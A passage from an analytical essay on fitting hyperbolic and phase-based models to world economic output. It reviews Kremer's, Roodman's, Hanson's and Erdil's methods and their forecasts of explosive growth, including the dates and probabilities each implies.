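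Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. He had started by testing B = 1 and only partly rewritten the essay to focus on B > 0. The change matters most for the radiocarbon graphs. If population rises tenfold, B = 1 predicts that the growth rate also rises tenfold, which a rough graph might show or rule out. B = 0.5 predicts a rise of about threefold, which is much easier to mistake for noise.

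The objection does not undermine Garfinkel's regression, because the interval for the exponent B includes zero and excludes 1. But the regression is not evidence against a lower positive exponent. Garfinkel suggested that accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 would be consistent with the hyperbolic hypothesis if the estimated B was not significantly below 0.5. His actual interval, estimated over a somewhat longer period, extends to about 0.5.

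### Choices a forecaster has to report

A sample's start date can change the result on its own. Kremer's million-year sample includes the contrast between hunting and farming, but a sample that starts in 5000 BCE leaves it out. The end date matters too. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates from different periods in De Long's series. Growth from about 0 to 500 CE implies a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 in the later twentieth century. A forecaster should give the singularity date implied by each of several periods, including at least one that leaves out 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

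The choice between population and output hardly affects measured growth before 1500, but it matters greatly afterwards. Between 1800 and 2000, population in De Long's tables rose sevenfold, while output rose 59-fold without his adjustment for new goods and 234-fold with it. Since "GWP" could refer to either output series, a forecaster has to say which one was used in the fit.

How much weight the early data points deserve depends on what one thinks drives acceleration. If growth is equally likely to speed up in any century, each century should count the same, and the period since 1700 makes up less than 3% of the record since 10,000 BCE. Christiano instead expects growth to speed up after some number of doublings, however long they take. If each doubling counts the same, the period since 1700 makes up nearly half of the GWP record, and the guesses about 10,000 BCE matter far less.

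## Fitting a hyperbolic model to world output

The easiest way to fit a hyperbola is to choose axes on which it becomes a straight line. Taking logarithms of the solution y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B) gives

log y = constant − (1/B) × log(T − t)

Plotting GWP against the years left until the singularity date T, with both axes logarithmic, turns a hyperbola into a straight line whose slope gives the scale exponent B. Roodman drew this graph with T at 2047. The points from 10,000 BCE to 2019 lie remarkably close to a line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. Extended forward, the line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times the GWP of 2007, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

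### Choosing the date first

Plotting any point on this graph requires choosing T first, and that choice affects the slope. On Roodman's figures, a line through the points for 1700 and 2019 gives a B of 0.48 if T is 2047, but 0.31 if T is 2100. The years in between help to decide which T is better. For 1913, the line with T at 2047 gives $2.9 trillion and the line with T at 2100 gives $4.8 trillion, compared with $2.8 trillion in the data.

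The data favor 2047 over 2100, but a forecaster who has searched for the date that makes the points line up can't treat their straightness as independent support for the curve. Treating that date as known when estimating the slope, as von Foerster probably did, also makes the margin of error too narrow. Roodman took 2047 from a statistical model, described below, rather than picking it by eye, but he had fitted that model to the same data.

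The axes also make errors hard to see. The vertical axis covers a 46,000-fold increase in GWP, so a point can be 30% off the line and still seem to lie on it.

If B is assumed to be 1, one can plot the reciprocal of GWP, as Yakovenko did with population, and read T from the point where the fitted line reaches zero, without choosing a date first. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) applies this method to Maddison's estimates and reports a good fit from 1000 to 1955, although the estimate for the year 1 is 77% away from the curve. From about 1955, growth was slower than the line predicts. The line would have reached zero 17 years later, so T is about 1972.

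The same paper reports no takeoff around the Industrial Revolution, but a plot of reciprocals is a poor way to detect one. By 1820 the reciprocal of GWP had fallen to a sixth of its value in the year 1000, so all later growth is compressed into the bottom sixth of the graph.

### Near-perfect fits with different dates

Korotayev and Malkov's *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses least squares to fit hyperbolas to Maddison's figures for the years 1 to 1973. For GWP, the curve with B = 0.5 reaches infinity on 23 July 2005 and has an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.9986. The curve with B = 1 reaches infinity in 1987 and has an R² of 0.9956. For population, the curve with B = 1 reaches infinity in 2014 and the curve with B = 0.5 in 2065, both with an R² above 0.996.

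They were describing growth before the 1970s, when they think the hyperbolic pattern ended, so the failed dates don't count against them. But the results show that a high R² is weak evidence that the predicted date is right.

It doesn't even say much about the fit to early history. The better of the two GWP curves, with the date rounded to 2006 as in their graph, is

GWP = 17,749,573 / (2006 − t)²

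in billions of dollars. For the year 1 this gives $4.4 billion, while Roodman's series has $78 billion. For 1500 it gives $69 billion against his $274 billion. These misses hardly affect R², which depends on squared errors in dollars, because GWP had reached $16 trillion by 1973. A curve that passes close to the last few points will get a very high R² whatever it does in the first 1,500 years.

### Kremer's regression of growth on level

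Regressing the growth rate on population avoids having to choose in advance the date at which the hyperbola goes to infinity. Kremer calculated the average yearly growth rate between each population estimate and the next, then estimated how that rate depends on the population at the start of the interval. In his simplest version, with 37 intervals, the growth rate in percent is about 0.52 times the population in billions, and the constant term is indistinguishable from zero. For 1960, when the population was 3 billion, this gives growth of 1.6% a year, compared with an actual rate of 2.0% over the following decade.

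That version assumes B = 1. Kremer also let the data choose the exponent, using the equation

growth rate = constant + K × P^B

where P is population and K sets the pace. For the period from one million BCE to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. He stopped at 1960 in this version because the last two growth rates might already reflect the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as societies grow richer. Including them lowered B to 1.03. When he stopped giving longer intervals more weight, he got 0.91 for the period to 1960 and 1.43 for the period to 1980.

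The standard error of 0.112 therefore considerably understates the uncertainty. Kremer advised treating these estimates with caution, because a fairly wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

Long intervals are also a problem because hyperbolic growth speeds up during each one, making the average growth rate higher than the rate at the starting population. Kremer knew this, and when he used only evenly spaced intervals, nearly all of them 200 years long, his coefficient on population rose from about 0.5 to 1.11.

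Roodman objects to how Kremer's equation handles random errors. Kremer adds one error to each interval's growth rate, as if chance events had no further effects. But under a hyperbolic law, a lucky period makes the population larger, and a larger population grows faster.

Suppose a population of 100 grows by 20% in its first period, and its growth rate is proportional to its size. After four periods it reaches 268. If good luck adds 20 percentage points to growth in the first period only, it reaches 362. If bad luck subtracts 20 points instead, it reaches 193. The shocks are the same size, but the good one leaves the population 94 higher and the bad one only 75 lower. This asymmetry increases with time, so the same error term can't suit both ten-year and thousand-year intervals. Kremer had noted in a footnote that an explicitly stochastic model would bring complications of this kind.

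Roodman tested how much this matters in practice by simulating histories in which the true B was 0.552 and estimating B from each with both Kremer's method and his own. The estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's, but on average they were only 0.019 too high. Roodman's method was bound to do better, since he generated the histories with his own model. The test suggests that Kremer's method is imprecise but not badly biased, so the objection probably doesn't explain why Kremer's estimate of B is about twice Roodman's.

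### A model with random shocks

Roodman's alternative keeps the hyperbolic law and adds two terms to it:

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP, and s and B have the same meanings as before. The constant δ is negative if what society has built up, including its knowledge, tends to decay. The shocks represent plagues, wars, lucky inventions and everything else that the law leaves out.

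To make the shocks accumulate consistently over intervals of any length, Roodman lets them arrive continuously. This turns the model into what mathematicians call a diffusion:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dY is the change in GWP over an instant dt, dW is a random step whose variance equals the time elapsed, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Dividing by Y gives shocks to the growth rate of size σ·Y^(B/2), which get larger as the economy grows.

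Roodman chose this form because he could solve it, not for any deeper reason. If X = Y^(−B), then without shocks or decay X falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity date, just as the reciprocal of GWP does when B is 1. With shocks, X zigzags downward. GWP becomes infinite when X hits zero, which Roodman calls an explosion. The mathematician William Feller studied processes like X in 1951, and their probability distributions have known formulas. Roodman acknowledges that B governs both the trend and the size of the shocks, so the model may misjudge how random history has been.

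Roodman then fits the model by maximum likelihood. Given GWP at one date, the model yields a probability distribution for GWP at the next, whether that is ten or 5,000 years later. He chooses the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole sequence of actual figures most probable. He gives the most ancient figures a third as much weight as the modern ones because they are less certain.

His preferred version, from 2020, uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950. It estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05). The constant δ is about −0.003% a year, indistinguishable from zero. Starting from GWP in 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years.

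That range covers only the uncertainty about the median that comes from estimating the parameters. It leaves out the random shocks that could move the actual date earlier or later. Roodman's formulas imply that even if the parameters were known exactly, these shocks would spread the middle 90% of explosion dates from about 2039 to 2059.

Roodman also simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE onward. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these. The simulated histories vary so widely, however, that the real series could easily stay near the middle, especially since Roodman had fitted the model to that series. In a smaller batch of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE.

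A stricter check is to find each observation's percentile in the distribution the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be unrelated to the next. Roodman's preferred version passes the test for evenness, though he suspects this is only because it has so few observations. It fails the test for independence, because the percentiles climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and from 1960 onward each is lower than the one before. The errors therefore have a pattern that the model doesn't capture, and its formal margins of error are probably too narrow.

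### Other samples and other series

The table shows Roodman's four main versions, with standard errors in brackets. The last column gives the probability that the economy never explodes, starting from GWP in 2019.

| First year | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion year | Chance of no explosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 8 × 10^−70 |
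| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 4 × 10^−154 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 7 × 10^−44 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 5 × 10^−139 |

The estimate of B stays well above zero throughout, but the date moves by up to 32 years. Adding annual data to the preferred version delays the date by 26 years. Roodman prefers data at ten-year intervals because annual figures may include short booms and slumps around a trend. Growth tends to slow after a boom, which can make a larger economy look like a cause of slower growth.

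This is a reasonable argument, but it counts against the model. Roodman says a correct diffusion model would need no adjustment for the spacing of the data. If adding the years in between changes the answer this much, the model is probably wrong about how GWP behaves from year to year. The extra years also all come from a period in which growth mostly did not accelerate. Roodman calls his preference for the 2047 version mild.

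Fitted to the million-year series with annual data after 1950, the model gives humanity a 98% chance, as of one million BCE, of never reaching an explosion. Roodman simulated 99 histories from that date, and only one took off. He suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, or that the model is substantially incomplete, which he says it surely is.

Errors in the ancient figures appear to matter less. When Roodman lowered all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, dividing the earliest by about 2.7 and leaving the latest almost unchanged, the median moved to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. But because this test shifts neighboring figures together, it is a weak check on errors in a single figure, such as the population in the year 1, which by itself can create or remove the acceleration before 1500.

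The end date of the data matters more. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding 19 years of data moved it back 16 years, to 2047, which suggests that growth was slower than the fitted law implies. Korotayev and Malkov's best curve for GWP, fitted by a different method to data ending in 1973, put the explosion 32 years after the data ended, compared with 31 and 28 years for Roodman's fits to 2000 and 2019.

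An earlier fit, in Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, gave a relatively late date of 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output. They took their output figures from De Long. When Roodman fitted his own model to De Long's series up to 2000, he got 2022.

He also fits the model to other variables. For world population, he estimates B at 0.56 and a median explosion year of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The late date presumably reflects the fall in birth rates. For GWP per person, B is 1.7 and the median year is 2028. For income per person in France, his stand-in for the richest economies, B is 0.95 and the median year is 2065. The last two fits don't deserve much trust, because the median simulated path for each, starting from 10,000 BCE, explodes by 6600 BCE.

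### Why the model makes an explosion almost certain

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but in his preferred version the chance that output never becomes infinite is only about 10^−69.

Every path in the model either explodes or eventually decays toward zero. On no path does growth settle permanently at 2% a year or GWP level off. At the estimated parameter values, growth outpaces decay whenever GWP is above roughly $69 million a year, which is what about 170,000 people would produce at $400 each. To escape an explosion, the world economy would have to shrink about a millionfold from its 2019 size, and 10^−69 is the probability of enough bad luck to cause that.

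Its exact size means very little, since it depends on δ, which Roodman can barely distinguish from zero. But no plausible change in the estimates makes it large. Even if decay were ten times as fast as he estimates and the other parameters stayed the same, his formula would give only about 10^−45.

The main uncertainty is whether the equation will describe the future at all. Roodman says in a footnote that his simulations include random shocks and the imprecision of the estimates, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. He puts the chance of no explosion under the hyperbolic law at 10^−69, so a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that the law still holds gets a 30% chance of an explosion. If Roodman's figure were 1% instead, the forecaster would get 29.7%.

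Roodman tests the hyperbolic law against one alternative, steady exponential growth with random shocks, and overwhelmingly rejects that alternative. But the alternative has a single underlying growth rate for all twelve thousand years, which is clearly wrong. So the test doesn't show that a hyperbola fits the data better than a few periods of exponential growth at different rates.

### Starting from the level or from the current growth rate

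The growth that Roodman's model predicts depends on the current size of GWP, not on how fast GWP has been growing. This greatly affects the projected date, because by 2019 the economy was growing far more slowly than the fitted curve implies for an economy of that size.

The formula T − t = 1/(B·g) shows the size of the gap. With B = 0.55 and a singularity date of 2047, there were 28 years left in 2019, so the growth rate on the curve should have been

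g = 1/(0.55 × 28) ≈ 6.5% a year

But GWP rose from $36.8 trillion in 2000 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is only about 3.65% a year. If the forecaster keeps B at 0.55 and starts from that rate, the time left is

T − t = 1/(0.55 × 0.0365) ≈ 50 years

and the singularity date moves from 2047 to about 2069. Starting from 2.5% a year, the most that Roodman's inside view expects growth to settle at, would move it to about 2092.

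These calculations ignore the constant δ, which is too small to matter, and the random shocks. The shocks matter somewhat more because they pull typical growth a little below the average, which Roodman's estimates of s and B imply was about 7% in 2019.

Since nobody expects infinite output, a finite milestone may be more useful. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. With B = 0.55, growth passes that rate about six years before the singularity date. That would be around 2041 starting from the level of GWP, or around 2063 starting from its recent growth rate.

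The better starting point depends on why growth has been slow. In Roodman's model, the shortfall since 1960 is a run of bad luck that has no bearing on future growth. The model allows this because its shocks are so large. His estimates imply that, at the size of the 2019 economy, a typical shock changes growth by about 10 percentage points in a single year. But in his data, yearly growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. Actual growth has been much steadier than the model implies, so bad luck is a poor explanation for decades of slow growth. The recent rate therefore seems the better starting point.

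Even the later date depends on growth starting to accelerate again. GWP grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, which should have more than tripled the growth rate if B = 0.55. Instead, it fell from 4.9% a year in the 1960s to 3.5% in the 2010s.

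## Fitting a sequence of growth phases instead

The slowdown since the 1960s is hard to reconcile with hyperbolic growth but would be less surprising if growth comes in phases. In 2000, Hanson fitted a sequence of phases to GWP, and in 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil used Hanson's results to estimate how long the present phase will last. Hanson's projections put the start of the next phase within about a century, if it isn't already overdue, while Erdil's median estimate is more than two centuries away.

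### Adding exponentials together

Hanson starts from De Long's GWP series and expresses output as the number of people it could support at subsistence. For dates before 10,000 BCE he replaces De Long's figures with two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people in 2,000,000 BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. His simplest model is a sum:

GWP = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term grows exponentially with its own doubling time D, and c sets its size at time zero. A slow term that starts large dominates until a faster one overtakes it, and total output then grows at close to the faster rate.

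Four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the data closely. Hanson identifies the two slowest with hunting and farming and the fastest with industry. He has no clear interpretation for the 58-year term, which seems to be needed only because the move from farming to industry was more gradual than a sum of three terms allows.

Roodman points out that, taken literally, the sum implies that the growth that led to every economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too low to notice. Hanson's industrial term doubles every 15 years and became the largest in 1903, so in the year 1 it would have been about 10^38 times smaller, far less than one person's subsistence. The sum therefore can't be a history of actual industries, though it may describe the shape of the curve well.

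### Sharp and gradual transitions

Hanson prefers another version, which combines the phases with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other. They call it a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. If x is the output of the old phase and y that of the new one, their combined output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When the power a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A higher a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. This is because combined output grows at a weighted average of the two phases' growth rates, and the weight on the new phase is y^a/(x^a + y^a). If a is small, this weight rises slowly even while y is growing much faster than x.

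With this formula, Hanson needs only three phases:

| Phase | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of GWP | Speed-up over the previous phase | Power a of the transition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 246-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | over 9.2 | 144-fold | 0.094 |

The doublings compare output at the end of each phase with what the earlier phases alone would have produced by then. Hanson reads the powers as a sign that farming replaced foraging, because the two competed for land and labor, and that farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

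The last row of the table is odd because a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never come close to sustaining. The phase also supposedly became dominant only in 2020. In the model, the growth of the past two centuries is part of a long transition that is only half complete. The weighted average gives growth of about 5.7% a year in 2020 and 8% in 2100.

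Hanson's preferred model also fails to explain the recent slowdown. Roodman's figures put growth between 2000 and 2019 at 3.65% a year. De Long's adjustment for new goods, which Hanson's data include, would add perhaps 0.7 points, still leaving growth below the model's 5% or more. Paul Christiano raised this problem with Erdil, who agreed that no one had yet written a good model of phases. Phases could explain steady modern growth only in a model where the industrial transition is already over and output doubles every 15 or 20 years.

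The fitted powers also show how long each transition takes, measured from when the new phase has 10% of the weight in the growth rate to when it has 90%. The switch to farming took about 2,400 years, around 1% of the time foragers needed to double their output. The switch to industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, or nearly half a farming-era doubling time. In his Overcoming Bias post *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson claims that each transition fit within a quarter of the previous doubling time. By this measure, that is true of farming in his own fit but not of industry.

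He has also tried to test the model on prehistory. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that if foraging was one long phase, growth should have picked up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was nearly at full speed about 5,000 years ago. There should have been no separate revolution in human behavior around 50,000 years ago, though many had suggested one. He cites archaeologists who found stone-tipped spears dating from 200,000 years earlier than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artifacts typical of much later sites.

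This is weak support, because Hanson admits the data for these eras are pretty poor, and evidence of gradual change would fit a hyperbola at least as well. The prediction also conflicts with his paper, in which the switch to farming is sharp. Spreading that switch over tens of thousands of years would require giving it the low power he estimated for industry, which stretches it to about 60,000 years.

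### How much the close fit is worth

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for the CES version. Each model has eight adjustable parameters, and he fitted them to 54 data points, many of which are rough guesses. The foraging phase depends on just three population figures: his two new ones and the usual 4 million for 10,000 BCE. The geneticists he relies on said only that they could not reject exponential growth over that period, which is much weaker evidence than observing it.

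In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complains that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, does not measure the quality of fit systematically. Hanson did make one useful check by refitting both models to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The sum gave a 35-fold increase and the CES version 22-fold; the actual increase was 37-fold. The CES version got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right (6.4 years, compared with 6.3 in the full data) but placed the transition forty years too late.

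Hanson concludes that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. That seems right, but he chose the number of phases after seeing the whole record, so his test was easier than a real forecast made in 1900 would have been.

### Hanson's next phase

Hanson projects another phase by assuming that it will resemble the earlier ones in how many times output doubles before the switch and how much faster the new phase grows. Since foraging and farming provide little evidence, he adds a third case, the growth of animal brains. Maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years after the Cambrian explosion 550 million years ago, or about 16 times in all.

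In the CES version, if the next speed-up matched one of the three past ones (152-fold from brains to foraging, then 246-fold and 144-fold), the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively. Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate. But the sum of exponentials, fitted to the same data, gives a range of about 0.05 to 4 years, because it includes the smaller speed-ups on either side of the unexplained 58-year phase.

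Hanson's published projections have varied accordingly. The earliest in the table comes from *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a 1998 mailing-list message, and the latest from *Economics Of The Singularity*, which he wrote for IEEE Spectrum in 2008.

| Source | Doubling time of the next phase | When it begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| May 2000, sum of exponentials | 0.05 to 4 years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
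| May 2000, CES | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | A week to a month | Overdue, or by about 2075 |

Each date comes from assuming that the industrial phase lasts as many doublings as one earlier phase. The latest date in each of the two middle rows uses brain growth as that earlier phase. When Hanson counts only the doublings of a phase's own term while it dominates, the CES dates become 2067, 2075 and 2120. Different ways of counting therefore move the projected date of the next phase by more than a century.

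Hanson's 2008 figures also contain a slip. He writes that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold from a doubling time of about 15 years, which gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. His stated range of a week to a month better fits the earlier paper's doubling time of 6.3 years.

In the abstract of the final version of his paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. He was much bolder in the conclusion of the May version, where he found it hard to escape the view that a very dramatic change was likely. The caution in the abstract suits the evidence better, because he estimates the speed of the next phase from two past speed-ups and an analogy with brains, and its date from a count of doublings that the present phase may already have exceeded.

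### Erdil's estimate of how long the phase will last

Erdil takes the lengths of the past phases from Hanson's paper, 8.9 doublings for foraging and 7.5 for farming, and counts about 10 so far for industry. He assumes that each phase's length, measured in doublings, is a random draw from an exponential distribution. This means that a phase is equally likely to end during any doubling, however long it has already lasted, so he does not treat the next phase as overdue.

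Erdil estimates the unknown rate λ at which phases end. He starts with a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when nothing is known about a quantity. Here the prior is proportional to 1/λ, so a rate between 1% and 2% per doubling is as likely in advance as one between 10% and 20%. He then updates the prior on the three phases and finds the remaining length by simulation.

The calculation also has an exact solution. What follows is a reconstruction rather than Erdil's own derivation, but it reproduces the 14% that he reports. For a given λ, the probability density of a phase that lasts 8.9 doublings is λe^(−8.9λ), and for 7.5 doublings it is λe^(−7.5λ). The present phase has not ended, so it contributes only the probability of lasting at least 10 doublings, e^(−10λ). Multiplying these by the prior gives

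λ·e^(−26.4λ)

where 26.4 is the sum of the three lengths. The chance that the phase survives another r doublings is e^(−rλ). Averaging this over the possible values of λ, weighted by the expression above, gives

P(more than r further doublings) = (26.4 / (26.4 + r))²

For r = 2 this is (26.4/28.4)², or 86%, so the phase has a 14% chance of ending within two doublings. The chance is 7% for one doubling and 29% for five, and the median remaining length of the phase is 10.9 doublings. If output keeps doubling every 20 years or so, two doublings take about 40 years, five take about a century, and the median is about 220 years.

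Erdil also gives a quicker estimate, in which a phase that has lasted 10 doublings suggests a rate of about 10% per doubling, and so a median of 7 doublings. This treats the rate as known. The longer calculation allows for a rate well below 10%, at which the phase could last a very long time.

### How much evidence would change the forecast

Erdil uses the 14% as a starting point, which a forecaster then adjusts using what is known about the present. A 14% chance is odds of roughly 1 to 6, so to reach even odds of a phase change within two doublings, a forecaster needs evidence that is about six times as likely if the change is that close as if it is further away. Evidence that is only twice as likely would raise the chance to about 24%.

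Erdil thought in 2022 that the available evidence fell far short of sixfold. Most of it concerned artificial intelligence, the only serious candidate he then saw for causing a new phase. He agreed that the world looked most like one two to five doublings away from a change, but he thought the link from larger AI systems to a transformed world economy was too uncertain for this evidence to outweigh the prior.

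That judgment dates from 2022, and a forecaster has to make it again with current evidence. Erdil later discussed his forecasts with a colleague in Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US growth above 5% a year was then around 2055 to 2060. Growth of 5% in one country is a much lower threshold than a new growth phase for the world, so this isn't a direct revision of his earlier number, but it does show that he doesn't treat the outside view as a complete forecast.

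### How sensitive the answer is

Erdil also ran the calculation with a Pareto distribution, under which very long phases are much more common. He applies it to the number of doublings plus one. The same steps then lead to a similar formula with logarithms of the lengths:

P(more than r further doublings) = (6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + r)/11)))²

Here 6.83 is the sum of the natural logarithms of 9.9, 8.5 and 11. The chance of a change within two doublings falls to about 5%, so raising it to even odds would take evidence that is about twenty times as likely if the change comes that early as if it doesn't.

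Erdil prefers the exponential distribution because the number of doublings is already a logarithm of output, and he doubts that something like 9,000 doublings is physically possible. The reconstructed Pareto formula strongly supports his objection, since it gives a 25% chance of more than 9,000 further doublings, which is not credible. This discredits the far end of the Pareto distribution, but it does not show that the exponential distribution is right about the next two doublings.

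The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions. The first two rows are Erdil's models, and the rest are variations on the exponential one.

| Assumption | Chance of a change within two doublings | Median further doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, Jeffreys prior | 14% | 11 |
| Pareto, Jeffreys prior | 5% | 175 |
| Every value of λ equally likely in advance | 20% | 7 |
| Every average length equally likely in advance | 7% | 26 |
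| Foraging left out | 10% | 18 |
| Brain growth added as a phase of 16 doublings | 13% | 11 |
| The 58-year phase counted separately | 20% | 7 |
| Phases have a typical length | 30% | 4 |

The priors in the third and fourth rows both seem neutral, but the chance is almost three times as high with one as with the other. With only two past phases, the choice between these priors matters more than whether one includes foraging or brains, though it would hardly matter with dozens of phases.

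The last row replaces the exponential distribution with a gamma distribution with a shape of 4, in which lengths cluster around an average and have a standard deviation of half that average. A phase that has already lasted 10 doublings is then more likely to end soon than a new one is, and the evidence needed for even odds falls from sixfold to less than two and a half. Erdil also tried a gamma distribution and found the results somewhat more pessimistic than with the exponential but not very different, so the large effect in the table comes from assuming in advance that phases have fairly similar lengths.

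That assumption has some support. The lengths of the foraging and farming phases differ by only 19%, and two draws from an exponential distribution would be that close only about 9% of the time. Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a new way of growing may be proportional to the size of the economy. If so, each doubling brings more chances than the one before, and phases should tend to end at about the same scale. Still, the similarity between the two lengths could easily be a coincidence, especially since so little is known about the foraging era.

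### What counts as a phase

Nobody knows when the foraging phase began. Erdil notes that it might go back only to about 200,000 BCE, a tenth as far back as Hanson assumes. The start date hardly affects Erdil's calculation, which depends on how many times output doubled rather than how long that took. Even a founding population ten times as large would remove only 3.3 doublings and raise the 14% to 15%.

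Hanson's projection is far more sensitive to how long forager growth took. If the same growth took a tenth of the time, foragers' output doubled about every 22,000 years, and farming output doubled only about 25 times faster. A similar speed-up now would cut his 6.3-year doubling time to three months, rather than 1.3 weeks.

One critic of Erdil's forecast raised a more basic objection, that the word "phase" suggests a common law behind what could be three barely related periods. The critic argued that two transitions of similar importance need not have similar causes. The transitions to farming and industry do look rather different. Populations took up farming at separate times in many places, while the Industrial Revolution spread from one part of Europe and no single technology drove it.

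Erdil granted that his forecast alone did not justify the word "law". He replied that anyone who expects the present growth rate to last forever also assumes a law, and a worse one given how much the rate has changed over thousands of years. His calculation uses only the number of doublings in each phase and does not require the transitions to share a cause. This is a fair defense of making an estimate, but the calculation still depends on the lengths of past phases being informative about the length of the present one, which they aren't if the transitions have nothing in common.

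Economists using other methods also find different breaks in growth. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it) rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again favor constant amounts over exponential growth. Constant amounts would make the percentage growth rate fall gradually between breaks, which resembles the slowdown since the 1960s more than anything in Hanson's model does.

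The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, reports that Philippon briefly suggests treating the breaks as random, with a chance of about 0.5% to 1% each year. That gives an 18% to 33% chance of at least one break over 40 years, compared with Erdil's 14%. But most of these breaks would be far smaller than the arrival of farming. A forecaster who uses a base rate for phase changes has to decide how large a change must be to count, since smaller ones are more frequent.

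Both of Hanson's transitions made growth faster, and Erdil assumes the next will too. The industrial phase could instead end in slower growth or decline. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate probabilities from short runs, gives a 3 in 4 chance that the next transition will be an acceleration, given that both earlier ones were. This would cut Erdil's 14% chance of an acceleration within two doublings to about 10%. The rule is crude, but two cases are far too few to rule out a slowdown.

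### Why phases do not rule out an explosion

If the next growth phase resembled the past ones at all, it would easily count as explosive growth by Davidson's standard of 30% a year, even though people sometimes present growth phases as the sober alternative to a hyperbola. Output that grows at 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years. Starting from a doubling time of 20 years, a speed-up of less than eightfold would be enough to reach that rate. In Hanson's fit, growth sped up more than a hundredfold in both past transitions.

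In Hanson's illustration, a new phase with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040. Even if the next phase doubled output only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than any earlier phase, it would be over in 40 years with output up a millionfold.

If such phases keep coming, they also lead to infinite output at a finite date. Suppose output now doubles every 15 years, each phase lasts nine doublings, and each new phase is a hundred times faster than the last. The present phase takes 135 years, the next takes 16 months, and the one after that takes about five days. Infinitely many phases would fit into less than 137 years. Roodman points out that a cascade of such revolutions in Hanson's model would itself be a singularity, even though growth within each phase is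 exponential.

Hanson's growth phases also imply a scale exponent. In the CES version, the growth rate doubled 7.9 times between foraging and farming, while output doubled 8.9 times. Under the law g = s·y^B, this gives a B of 7.9/8.9, or about 0.9. The step from farming to industry gives about 0.95, or 0.8 if the industrial doubling time is 15 years rather than 6.3. All of these values are higher than Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for a smooth curve, so over a long enough span Hanson's phases approximate a rather steep hyperbola.

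Hanson considers an infinite series of phases unreasonable. He expects growth to reach fundamental physical limits at most a few decades after the next transition. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky concludes that there would still be a good chance of explosive growth this century if phases replaced the hyperbola. He concedes that the case would be somewhat weaker, because there is no strong reason for phases to follow a pattern in their timing or speed.

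Karnofsky is right about the size of a possible change, but its probability depends heavily on how one models the arrival of new phases. Under Roodman's hyperbola, an explosion is almost certain. Erdil's exponential model gives a 29% chance that the present phase ends within five doublings, or about a century. That 29% includes any chance that the phase ends in a slowdown.

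## Testing the two models against each other

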